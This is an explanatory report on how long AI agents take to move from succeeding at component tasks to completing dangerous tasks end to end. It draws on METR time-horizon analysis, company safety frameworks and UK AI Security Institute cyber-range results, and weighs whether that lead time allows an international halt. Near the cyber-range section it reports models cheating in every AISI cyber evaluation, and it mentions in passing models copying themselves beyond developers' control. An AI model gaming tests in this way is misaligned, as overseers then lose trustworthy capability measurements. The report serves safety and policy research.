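# How long AI systems take to go from succeeding at component tasks to completing a dangerous task end to end, and whether that is long enough for an international halt

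## What lead time means and why a halt might depend on it

Companies now run large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, as agents. A person gives an instruction, and the model uses software tools, reads the results and picks its next action, sometimes for hours without human direction. Governments and AI developers worry chiefly that such an agent might break into computer networks, help someone make a biological weapon, copy itself to machines its owners do not control, or automate AI research. Each of these is a long task made up of many smaller ones. Models have usually managed the smaller tasks before they could manage the long one, and the time in between can serve as a warning. Some proposals for controlling AI rely on that warning, and would have states stop training more powerful models once models can do the parts of a dangerous task but not yet the whole.

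To take over a company's network, an attacker surveys it, finds a weak machine, breaks in, collects passwords there, and uses them to reach the next machine, continuing until they control the whole network. An AI model might be able to do each of these steps when a tester sets it up as a separate exercise, but lose track of the task when it has to do them all in order. That model cannot yet take over the network.

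*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026 by the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, describes something close to this. Some of the institute's tests are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time. These exercises test one skill at a time, so the institute also built The Last Ones, a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, the second-best model, averaged 16 steps and never finished. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and became the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts.

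Models showed a similar gap in biology in late 2025. According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, they could retrieve the DNA sequences needed to design a plasmid (a ring of DNA used in genetic engineering) but struggled to produce the complete design, for example because they joined the sequences in the wrong order.

### The terms

A *component task* is a self-contained part of a larger task that testers set on its own, such as exploiting one known weakness in one machine. An *end-to-end task* is the whole task, which the AI system must complete from the starting instruction to the final result without human help. *Lead time* is the time between AI systems reaching a stated level of success on component tasks and reaching a stated level of success on the end-to-end task.

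People count lead time in months or in *model generations*, a generation being the step from one major release to the next by the same developer, such as from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to its GPT-6 Astra. Months are the safer unit because a model can improve within a generation, and a count of generations would record that improvement as taking no time. In the AI Security Institute's April results, Mythos Preview finished a simulated network called The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute later received a newer checkpoint, which is a version of the same model saved at a different point in its training. According to the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, that checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and also finished a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before.

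Governments do not get the whole lead time. Testers need weeks to run their tests, companies hold results back, and some models work inside a company for months before outsiders see them. *Usable warning* is the lead time left after subtracting these delays in testing, reporting and release. *Halt time* is the time from deciding that a halt is needed to training having stopped in the states concerned. In symbols, with L for lead time, D for the delays and H for halt time, a halt comes soon enough only if

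L − D ≥ H.

If AI systems succeed at the component tasks a year before they can complete the dangerous task end to end, and the warning takes four months to reach governments, states have eight months left to act. A halt that takes ten months to put in place would come too late. Even eight months is generous, because it assumes that governments decide on the day they receive the warning.

### Where the clock starts and stops

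L has no value until someone has picked two thresholds, and the choice can move the answer from a year to nothing.

The starting threshold is a level of success on component tasks. The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) set an unusually exact one for the danger that a model might copy itself and survive on the open internet. The company planned to test "simpler precursors" rather than the full ability, each of which a human specialist could complete in roughly two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, because Anthropic reasoned that developers can easily improve a model that succeeds 10% of the time. The model reached the threshold when it had passed half the tasks. Other testers use higher success rates. The research non-profit METR reports the length of task that a model completes at 50% and at 80% success. METR's *Task-Completion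 Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a 99% figure would require many more tasks and would be far more sensitive to a few broken ones.

Lead time can be defined to end at the first full success, at success in half of attempts, or at reliable success. On The Last Ones, the April checkpoint of Mythos Preview met only the first condition. The newer checkpoint succeeded in 6 out of 10 attempts, which, taken at face value, also meets the second condition but not the third.

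The same data give very different lead times depending on which thresholds are used. If lead time runs from the first success on an expert-level exercise to the first completed network, it is at most about a year. If it starts instead at a success rate that only Mythos Preview had reached, it is zero, because the same model supplied both results. If both thresholds require reliable success, the lead time had not ended even after two different models had taken over the network. One of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, solved all six of the longest component tasks in the AI Security Institute's narrow suite, which take a human expert more than eight hours, when there was no limit on how much text it could process. It finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

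Another weakness of "first success" is that it depends on how many times the testers try. A model that succeeds 2% of the time has an 18% chance of at least one success in 10 attempts (1 − 0.98¹⁰) and an 87% chance in 100. It also depends on the token budget, which caps how much text a model may read and write in one attempt. The institute allowed 100 million tokens on the simulated networks and found that Mythos Preview was still improving when it hit the cap. It kept the budget for its narrow suite at 2.5 million because, without a cap, the best models succeed too often for it to calculate how long a task they can handle. Whether a model crosses a threshold may therefore depend on the budget.

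The right stopping point depends on the danger. A criminal who can attack fifty companies can profit from a model that works three times in ten. A spy who gets one quiet attempt at a well-guarded target needs a model that almost always works. For a model that might escape its developers' control, even one success could be unacceptable, so the first full success seems like the right stopping point, or even a little late.

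Lead time also depends on how the end-to-end task is defined. In The Last Ones, the model starts with access to the network, faces no active defenders and isn't penalized for setting off alarms. The AI Security Institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once inside them, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. If the end-to-end task includes getting past defenders, the lead time is longer for the same model.

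### The buffers in early company policies

The safety policies that AI companies wrote in 2023 and 2024 already included the idea of acting on a warning before the danger arrives. Anthropic sorted models into safety levels, loosely modeled on laboratory biosafety levels, and committed to pausing training if a model was about to become too capable for the protections in place. It designed its warning tests to trigger before a model reached the dangerous level, with a planned sixfold buffer in "effective compute", which is roughly the amount of computation that training the model would have taken without any improvement in training methods. Anthropic planned a test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, plus one every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and better tools.

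The two numbers together determine how much warning the company could count on. Suppose a model just misses the trigger at one test, and effective compute has grown fourfold by the next. Compute can then grow by only another 50% (6 ÷ 4 = 1.5) before the model reaches the dangerous level. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, a rate chosen only to simplify the arithmetic, the sixfold buffer would last about nine months, but the company could count on only about two months of warning.

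In May 2024, Google DeepMind followed with the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. The company aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. It wanted early-warning tests that a model would pass before it came within sixfold, or three months, of a "critical capability level". By the same arithmetic, this leaves no warning time in the worst case, because a model that narrowly failed the warning tests in one round could reach the critical level by the next, unless the tests were designed to give warning earlier than required. If a model passed the warning tests before safeguards were ready, the company would pause further development or deployment, or add other measures such as more precise tests.

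OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) instead called for tests at every more-than-twofold increase in effective compute and gave no figure for a buffer. It relied on forecasting, because many safeguards "require adequate lead time to implement". In one of its example scenarios, staff discover a better prompting technique and project that a model still in training will reach "critical" cyber risk within six months. The company then stops developing that model until it has safeguards. The framework's scale for cyber risk also ran from component tasks to whole operations. It rated a model "medium" if it at least doubled the speed of human attackers on key tasks, "high" if it could carry out a whole operation from a detailed strategy, and "critical" if it could devise and execute a novel attack on a hardened target given only a goal.

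These buffers were meant to give a single company time to tighten its own security and safeguards, and their length did not account for negotiations between states. Tightening safeguards within one company takes a decision by its managers and some months of engineering.

They also proved hard to measure. In an October 2024 review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic admitted that its tests in one domain had not been explicitly designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and that its techniques could not give "confident buffer predictions". It had relied on observation and rough estimates instead. One round of tests had finished three days late, and the company lengthened the interval from three months to six so that its staff would not rush the work. It kept the fourfold rule for the time being. The online post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* describes the new version as requiring a full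 assessment after either six months or a more than fourfold rise in effective compute.

By February 2026, Anthropic was reporting that it was increasingly hard to rule out confidently that a model had crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research, and that doing so took more subjective judgment than it liked. That month it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy from scratch. The new version centers on published safety goals and Risk Reports, which cover all the company's deployed models and appear every three to six months, according to the news article *Anthropic Revises AI Safety Policy with Risk Reports*. In April, Anthropic clarified that it could still pause development when the policy didn't require a pause. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, opens with recommendations for the whole industry.

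Google DeepMind has stayed closer to its original design. Google DeepMind (2025) still described early-warning tests as the core of its risk assessment, and in April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels". These are set below the critical levels and trigger an assessment when a risk becomes significant, according to the newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. In April 2025, OpenAI replaced the beta version of its *Preparedness Framework* with a second version, which focuses on three areas of capability, including cybersecurity and biological and chemical work.

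### A halt that waits for a finding

A company that pauses on its own does not stop its competitors. Google DeepMind acknowledges in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* that some safeguards lose much of their social value unless all relevant developers adopt them. A *conditional international halt* applies the early-warning idea to states. Governments agree in advance on a finding that would make them stop frontier training (the training of the most capable new models), such as a model passing a certain set of tests. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose a treaty of this kind. Models above a set amount of training computation would come under strict oversight, and an international network of public safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

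Somebody then has to decide what the finding is. The 2024 proposal behind that treaty, *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, leaves the safety institutes to decide how close to losing control is too close, and grants that this will remain difficult. It suggests, as an example, that a developer might have to show a yearly risk below 0.002%, the level it says society accepts for nuclear reactors. No test of component tasks yields a number like that. Scholefield and colleagues also relay an objection from the researcher Luca Righetti that a model that passes a test for a dangerous capability is not necessarily dangerous, though one that fails is probably safe in that respect. For example, a model that answers questions about biology may still be unable to help a novice build a weapon. Righetti would therefore design tests convincing enough to persuade policymakers and the public to accept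 something as drastic as a pause.

That advice is sensible, but following it uses up lead time. The most convincing test of whether a model can do a dangerous task is a close imitation of the whole task, and by the time a model passes that, most of the lead time has gone. A halt triggered by success at component tasks leaves more time, but governments would have to stop an enormously valuable industry over something that no model has yet done. One option is to reverse the burden of proof, so that developers must show that a model is safe before they continue. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, whose work Scholefield and colleagues also review, argue for this.

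The idea of a conditional halt still has supporters. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, calls for a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, which would not require the two governments to trust each other. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, instead wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, followed by an attempt at an international slowdown deal. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, to whom Lifland was replying, considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, though he adds that his company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Lifland's pause does not depend on lead time, since it would start before any finding, but it would still have to take hold before the dangerous capability arrives.

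## How success on the parts becomes success on the whole

Any halt that waits for success at component tasks relies on a forecast of when the whole task will follow. The simplest forecast comes from multiplication. Suppose a task has n steps, the agent must get all of them right, and it succeeds at each one with probability p regardless of how the others went. It gets through two steps with probability p × p, through three with p × p × p, and through the whole task with probability

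S = pⁿ.

For a task of 32 steps, the length of The Last Ones, the rule gives:

| Success on each step | Success on all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

An agent that gets 90% of steps right would almost never finish. It would need to get each step right 97.9% of the time to finish half its attempts, and 99.97% of the time to finish 99% of them. Early agents roughly fit this pattern. According to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), they often had trouble stringing actions together even when they had the skills for each step.

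The same multiplication can make steady progress look like a sudden jump. Raising the success rate per step from 90% to 95% adds 16 percentage points to success on the whole, and the smaller rise from 95% to 98% adds another 33. Someone who counts only finished tasks sees almost no progress for a long time and then a rapid rise. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo made this argument in 2023 about "emergent abilities", skills that seemed to appear abruptly as language models grew. In arithmetic, for example, larger models seem to acquire the skill suddenly if a sum counts as correct only when every digit is right. When the researchers gave partial credit for close answers, they saw gradual improvement, and they concluded that many of the jumps came from the choice of score.

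For a dangerous task, though, all-or-nothing scoring is often the right choice, because an attacker who gets stuck at step 31 has not taken over the network. The jump in harm can be real even if the underlying skill grew smoothly. Success on individual steps is still worth measuring, because it shows progress earlier. But the differences that matter become very small as the whole task comes within reach. In 100 trials of a step, an agent with a 98% success rate fails about twice and an agent with a 99% rate about once. Testers could not tell the two apart from those results, yet on a 32-step task the first would finish 52% of the time and the second 72%.

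### Measuring tasks by human time

Real tasks rarely divide into equal steps, so METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to do it. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task at which it succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. When an agent succeeds, it is typically several times faster than a person, so a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily mean that the agent works for two hours.

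METR draws its tasks from three collections, HCAST, RE-Bench and SWAA. The tasks cover software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and range in length from a few seconds to about 30 hours. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. Each task usually has about four human attempts, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable human times and used an expert's estimate instead.

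The AI agent then gets the same instructions, usually six times per task, and a program scores the result. To these results METR fits a curve of the form

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t),

where p is the chance of success, t the human time, α the strength of the model and β how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the value of t at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average β of roughly 0.6 for the original tasks, which means that each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8.

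METR is fairly strict about what counts as one task. It treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could split them up. It counts a long debugging job at its full length when each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only in light of the last one. The people who supply the times are new to the work and take longer than someone who already knew the system would, so METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as what a new hire could do in two hours.

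The method became famous for its estimate of the *doubling time*, the number of months the best models' time horizon takes to double. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025. In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Only 5 of those 31 had measured human completion times. Using the larger suite, METR estimated a doubling time of 131 days, or 4.3 months, for models released since 2023, and 89 days for models released since 2024. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put METR's figure at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

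These figures cover different periods, so the drop from seven months to 4.3 is not purely a speed-up between the two publications. The older suite already gave 165 days (about 5.4 months) for models since 2023. The new tasks account for the rest of the drop, because they lowered the estimates for old models such as GPT-4 and raised those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. For the whole period since 2019, the combined data still gave 196 days (about 6.4 months).

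The trend seems more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis while allowing for error in the human completion times. Doubling times changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the spread between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. It is less clear how far the faster trend extends beyond software. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found the acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, which makes it easy for developers to train models on these tasks.

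### A constant chance of failure

With human time as the measure, the chain rule no longer needs a list of steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used METR's data to propose that an agent has a constant *hazard rate*. The hazard rate is the chance that the agent fails irrecoverably in the next unit of a task, given that it has not failed so far. If that chance is the same in every minute of human work, success declines like a radioactive substance:

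S = 0.5^(t ÷ T₅₀),

where T₅₀ is the 50% horizon. It doesn't matter how anyone divides up the task. An hour's work has the same chance of success whether one sees it as a single 60-minute task or as six 10-minute tasks in a row. Doubling the length squares the success rate, so an agent with an even chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

Ord's formula also predicts how much shorter a task has to be for the agent to do it more reliably. The 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5), and the 99% horizon about a seventieth of it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the 2025 paper, METR had measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. That is a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough to the prediction given the noise. Ord estimated that if horizons double every seven months,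 models would go from 50% to 80% success on tasks of a given length in about a year, and from 50% to 99% in about four years.

Humans didn't fit the pattern. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and more than 20% of the time on tasks of 12 hours. With a constant hazard rate, they would have succeeded on only 0.4% of the 12-hour tasks. Ord thought that people might be better at fixing earlier mistakes, or that the data might mix people of different ability.

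### The correction, and the dispute over it

In early 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted the same data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how things fail over time. It has one more parameter than Ord's model:

S = 0.5^((t ÷ T₅₀)^k).

If k is 1, the hazard rate is constant, as Ord had assumed. If k is below 1, the hazard rate falls as the task goes on, so an agent that gets through the first hour is less likely to fail in the next. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, and Ord accepted the correction within weeks. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* reports values of k clustered around 0.6 for AI agents, with little change as models improved, and about 0.37 for humans.

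The correction makes success look more likely on long tasks and less likely on short ones. The table compares the horizons from Ord's model, the Weibull curve with k = 0.6, and METR's curve with β = 0.6, each as a fraction of the 50% horizon.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a task 4 times the 50% horizon | Success at 16 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 0.32 | 1/69 | 6% | under 0.01% |
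| Falling hazard | 0.15 | 1/1,160 | 20% | 3% |
| METR's curve | 0.20 | 1/200 | 23% | 8% |

An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours would achieve 99% reliability on tasks of about nine minutes under a constant hazard, three minutes on METR's curve, and half a minute under the falling hazard. The data do not show which is right. Ord calls these horizons deeply uncertain and cites a case in which the Weibull curve's 99% horizon is a twentieth of METR's.

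Whether the hazard is constant or falling also affects how early a model first succeeds at long tasks. On a task four times as long as the agent's 50% horizon, the success rate is 6% with a constant hazard and 20% with a falling one. If testers make ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 48% with a constant hazard and 90% with a falling one. A model could therefore complete a dangerous task for the first time while that task is still far longer than anything it does dependably.

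Those ten-attempt figures are too high because attempts at the same task are not independent. On tasks near GPT-5's 50% horizon, METR found that the agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Ten independent attempts at even odds would almost guarantee at least one success, but with METR's mixture, ten attempts produce a success on only about two-thirds of the tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across METR's data. In 83% of the sets of repeated runs, every run had the same outcome, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent. For the task at four times the horizon, the chance of success in ten attempts is therefore between 20% and 90% on the falling-hazard curve, depending on how strongly the outcomes of repeated attempts are correlated.

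The meaning of Hamilton's k is also in doubt. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a curve of success against task length cannot show that the hazard falls within a task, because a mixture of easier and harder tasks produces the same curve. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of 30 minutes for some agent and the other half have a half-life of four hours, each with a constant hazard. Average success is 55% at one hour. A single constant hazard that matched this figure would predict 9% at four hours, but the average is 25%, because the agent still completes half of the easier tasks. The hazard therefore appears to fall as the agent works, even though it is constant within every task. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

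Zhao avoids this problem by comparing pairs of runs with single longer tasks. Under a constant hazard, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as hard as succeeding once at a two-hour task. If the hazard falls within a task, succeeding twice should be as hard as succeeding once at a task more than twice as long, and if it rises, less than twice as long. Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model in METR's data. For the five strongest models in the older release, pairs of runs from different batches pointed to a rising hazard. The evidence is weaker in the newer data, where the same test pointed to a rising hazard for three of the five strong models that Zhao could test this way, but not when Zhao used only tasks that humans had actually timed. Zhao says the results could also mean that tasks get harder for AI faster than they get longer for people.

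The averages in the table hold either way, because they describe success across many tasks of a given length, but the dispute changes how quickly success should be expected to rise on a single task. On the falling-hazard curve, going from 10% to 90% success takes 7.4 doublings of the time horizon, or 27 months at a doubling time of 3.6 months, but that curve averages over tasks of unequal difficulty. If k is about 2 within a single task, close to Zhao's typical estimate for the strongest models in the newer data, the same increase takes 2.2 doublings, or eight months. Reliability still comes later than the first success, but for a given network or research project it may not come much later.

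### From task length to months

If the time horizon keeps doubling at a steady pace, a difference in task length converts directly into time. A horizon of one hour has to double once to reach two hours, twice to reach four and three times to reach eight. In general,

lead time = doubling time × log₂(length of the whole task ÷ length of the component task).

| Whole task compared with component | Doublings | At 7 months | At 4.3 months | At 3.6 months |
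|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times as long | 2 | 14 months | 9 months | 7 months |
| 8 times | 3 | 21 months | 13 months | 11 months |
| 20 times (1 hour to 20 hours) | 4.3 | 30 months | 19 months | 16 months |
| 160 times (1 hour to a month's work) | 7.3 | 51 months | 31 months | 26 months |

The 20-hour row corresponds to The Last Ones. Someone who applied the seven-month figure in 2025 would have expected AI systems to take two and a half years to go from one-hour tasks to 20-hour tasks. At the latest rate, it would take about half as long. If progress continues to speed up during that time, even the last column overstates how long it would take.

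The formula also assumes the same success rate at both ends, but a cautious tester might well require a higher rate on the component tasks. Suppose testers issue the warning when a model succeeds at one-hour tasks 80% of the time. Since 80% horizons are about five times shorter than 50% horizons, that model already has a 50% horizon of around five hours. It is only two doublings from a 20-hour horizon, so the lead time at the latest rate is seven months instead of 16. On METR's curve, a model with a five-hour horizon succeeds at 20-hour tasks 23% of the time. If the end-to-end threshold is the first full success, a model may well have reached it before testers issue the warning.

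### Where the conversion breaks

Multiplying the steps' success rates assumes that the steps are independent, but an agent's early mistakes can affect its later steps. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested ten models in 23,392 attempts at tasks of different lengths. One of them, Qwen3 30B, succeeded at 76% of short tasks. Multiplication predicts that it would succeed at 33% of tasks four times as long (0.76⁴), but it succeeded at 22%. The paper attributes the difference to agents' tendency to stick with a wrong idea once they have formed it.

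The average across all ten models moved the other way, falling from 76% on short tasks to 51% on long ones, when multiplication would have predicted 34%. Part of that gap comes from averaging strong models, which barely declined, with weak ones. DeepSeek V3, one of the strong models, failed early in 2% of short tasks and 11% of very long ones, which suggests that the long tasks were not only longer but also harder from the outset.

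Success does not always decline gradually as tasks get longer. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) ran nine models through 10,664 attempts and found that multiplying the success rates of the steps described the decline best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In others, a strong model was nearly perfect up to some critical length and then collapsed. This pattern would make early warning difficult, because a model could pass every component test and still fail the whole task, until a modest improvement raised the critical length beyond the length of the task and the model began to succeed.

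A single hard step has a similar effect. Imagine 31 steps at which an agent succeeds 99.9% of the time and one at which it succeeds 5% of the time. The average is 97%, and a tester who put that average into the chain rule would predict 37% success on the whole. The true figure is 5%. If the steps are independent, this method never underestimates success on the whole, because the product of rates with a given average is highest when all the rates are equal. Once a new model masters the hard step, success on the whole jumps from 5% to about 97%. Claude Opus 4.6 may have faced such a step on The Last Ones, where it completed an average of 16 steps. If all the steps were equally hard, that average implies that it should have finished about one attempt in five. It never finished, though bad luck could also explain that.

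Recovering from mistakes, by contrast, raises the chance of finishing the whole task. An agent that succeeds at 90% of steps finishes a 32-step task 3% of the time. If it notices every failure and can retry each failed step once, it succeeds at 99% of steps and finishes 72% of the time. If it notices only half of its failures, it finishes 16% of the time. All three agents would get the same score on a component test that stops at the first answer. Developers could therefore shorten the lead time a good deal by teaching models to check their work, without changing the component results that were supposed to give the warning. Retrying helps only when a mistake is reversible. An agent can rerun a failed command, but setting off an alarm that brings in a defender may end the attempt.

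Length can also be a poor guide to difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the relationship between the two from METR's data, rather than assuming it, and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although the formula assigns both the same number of months. They do not dispute the overall exponential growth, but they see no reason why tasks longer than those in the current suite should follow the same line. Outside software, the link between length and difficulty can be even weaker. In its comparison across fields, METR excluded benchmarks on which, for most models, doubling the task length multiplied the odds of failure by less than 1.28, because a time horizon would have meant little there.

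METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and a program to judge the result. AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests did. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own internal work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's.

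A factor of 33 is five doublings, or 18 months at the latest rate. It would cancel out of the formula if the component task and the whole task were equally messy. But if testers measured the components in a tidy exercise and the dangerous task takes place in a real company's network, the lead time could be 18 months longer than the formula gives.

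## The first simulated network attacks completed from start to finish

Network attacks provide the best check on this arithmetic so far, because the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the leading models on both component tasks and complete attacks. AISI began in 2023 by questioning models in a chat window, then moved to capture-the-flag exercises, and later built simulated networks, or *cyber ranges*. Its results show when a model first completed an expert-level component task, when one first took over an entire simulated network, and what the models in between could do.

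### The component tasks

AISI's collection of component tasks, the narrow cyber suite, tests skills such as cryptography and reverse engineering (working out how a program behaves without its source code). AISI sorts the tasks by the experience a person would need to complete them. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a comparison AISI published in July 2026, used 70 of the suite's 96 tasks. Of these, 18 suit people with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 suit apprentices with one to three years' experience, 19 practitioners with three to ten years, and 8 experts with more than ten.

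According to the AI Security Institute (AISI), the best models succeeded at apprentice-level tasks less than 9% of the time in late 2023 and half the time two years later. A model first completed an expert-level task in April 2025. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* still described success at that level as occasional. A month later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at expert-level tasks 73% of the time.

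AISI also uses the suite to estimate time horizons. It timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. In November 2025 it estimated that time horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, measured at 80% success. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then scored well above even the faster trend, and AISI could not tell whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a new trend. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six tasks of eight hours or more, so AISI can no longer use the suite to measure the longest tasks the model can handle.

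The 4.7-month doubling time is fairly robust for the period before Mythos Preview. Leaving out any single model keeps it between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI calculated 4.2 months from METR's software results over roughly the same period, and *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, an independent analysis of five sets of tasks, found about five months. However, the estimate depends on the token budget, which AISI capped at 2.5 million per task. For models released over the past year, AISI's *More compute, more capability* found a trend about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens, which would shorten the doubling time by more than a third.

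### The two simulated networks

The Last Ones simulates a company network of about 20 machines across four subnets (separate sections). The attack takes 32 steps, from first surveying the network to gaining full control. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the final goal as stealing data from a protected internal database, and groups the steps into nine milestones so evaluators can credit partial progress.

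Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system, the computer equipment that runs plants and machinery. It has only seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, but it was first completed later than The Last Ones. When Mythos Preview failed at it in April, the model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure was little evidence of its skill with industrial equipment. Comparing attacks by their number of steps can be misleading, because the designers decide how much work counts as one step.

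Both ranges leave out the break-in, the defenders and any penalty for setting off alarms. Their designers also built in a route to the goal, so a model that keeps looking always has one to find, which isn't true of every real company.

The Last Ones is itself a large component task when compared with an attack on a well-defended company, so the lead time measured on it ends at an intermediate stage. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that tests now need active defenders, because models may soon succeed at capture-the-flag exercises too often for the results to distinguish between them. In July 2026 AISI also reported finding models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a success in the raw results may not demonstrate the skill the test was meant to measure.

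Epoch AI's review of the evidence on Mythos relays a more general objection from skeptics, that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on various cyber tests and no catastrophe followed its release. This is a fair objection to anyone who treats a completed simulated attack as proof of imminent disaster. But the absence of a catastrophe is weaker evidence about what the models can do, because the versions companies sell to the public have safeguards against misuse.

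### Twelve months or two

The main results, in order:

| Date | Result |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | First success at an expert-level narrow task |
| February 2026 | Release of Claude Opus 4.6, which averages 16 of 32 steps on The Last Ones and never finishes |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview averages 22 steps and finishes in 3 of 10 attempts |
| May 2026 | A newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finishes in 6 of 10 attempts, and finishes Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 |

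AI systems first completed a whole simulated attack twelve months after their first success at an expert-level task, and two months after the release of a model that could complete half the steps on average. Both intervals are about a month longer if the end-to-end threshold is success in more than half of attempts.

The longer lead time is more useful but harder to act on. To use it, a government would have had to stop frontier training in April 2025 on the evidence that a model had solved at least one difficult exercise, when models still failed most of the easier ones. Opus 4.6's result would have made a stronger case for stopping, but by then only two months remained.

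Even the published assessments of the AI Security Institute (AISI) gave little indication that a model would soon complete an attack from start to finish. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 said that models still struggled with realistic attacks that required success at several stages. AISI had tested models separately on each of the first three of nine stages in one of its ranges. Models increasingly completed the easiest stage, but their success rates on the other two remained low. That assessment covered models released up to October 2025. A model completed The Last Ones about four months after the report appeared.

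The average number of steps completed was also a poor measure of how close models were to finishing. Mythos Preview's average of 22 includes three attempts that completed all 32 steps. The other seven averaged about 18, hardly further than Opus 4.6. This adds some support to the idea that one hard step held Opus 4.6 back, though averages can't prove it because they don't show where each attempt stopped. If it is right, Opus 4.6 was one obstacle away from finishing, even though its average was only about half the steps.

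Scores on the component tasks looked just as undramatic. *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, from Digital Watch, gives average pass rates on AISI's advanced set of expert-level tasks of 52.4% for GPT-5.4, 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 71.4% for GPT-5.5. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both finished The Last Ones, which GPT-5.4 failed to do in ten attempts. A government watching only the component scores would have seen a 16-point increase from GPT-5.4 to Mythos Preview, and might reasonably have taken it for ordinary progress.

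Other developers' models soon finished the range too. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, and AISI reported on April 30 that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also finished The Last Ones, in 2 of 10 attempts (3 of 10 in AISI's May results). Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the head start promised to defenders was disappearing faster than expected. By July, four publicly released closed models had finished the range, the best of them in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts.

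### Checking the formula

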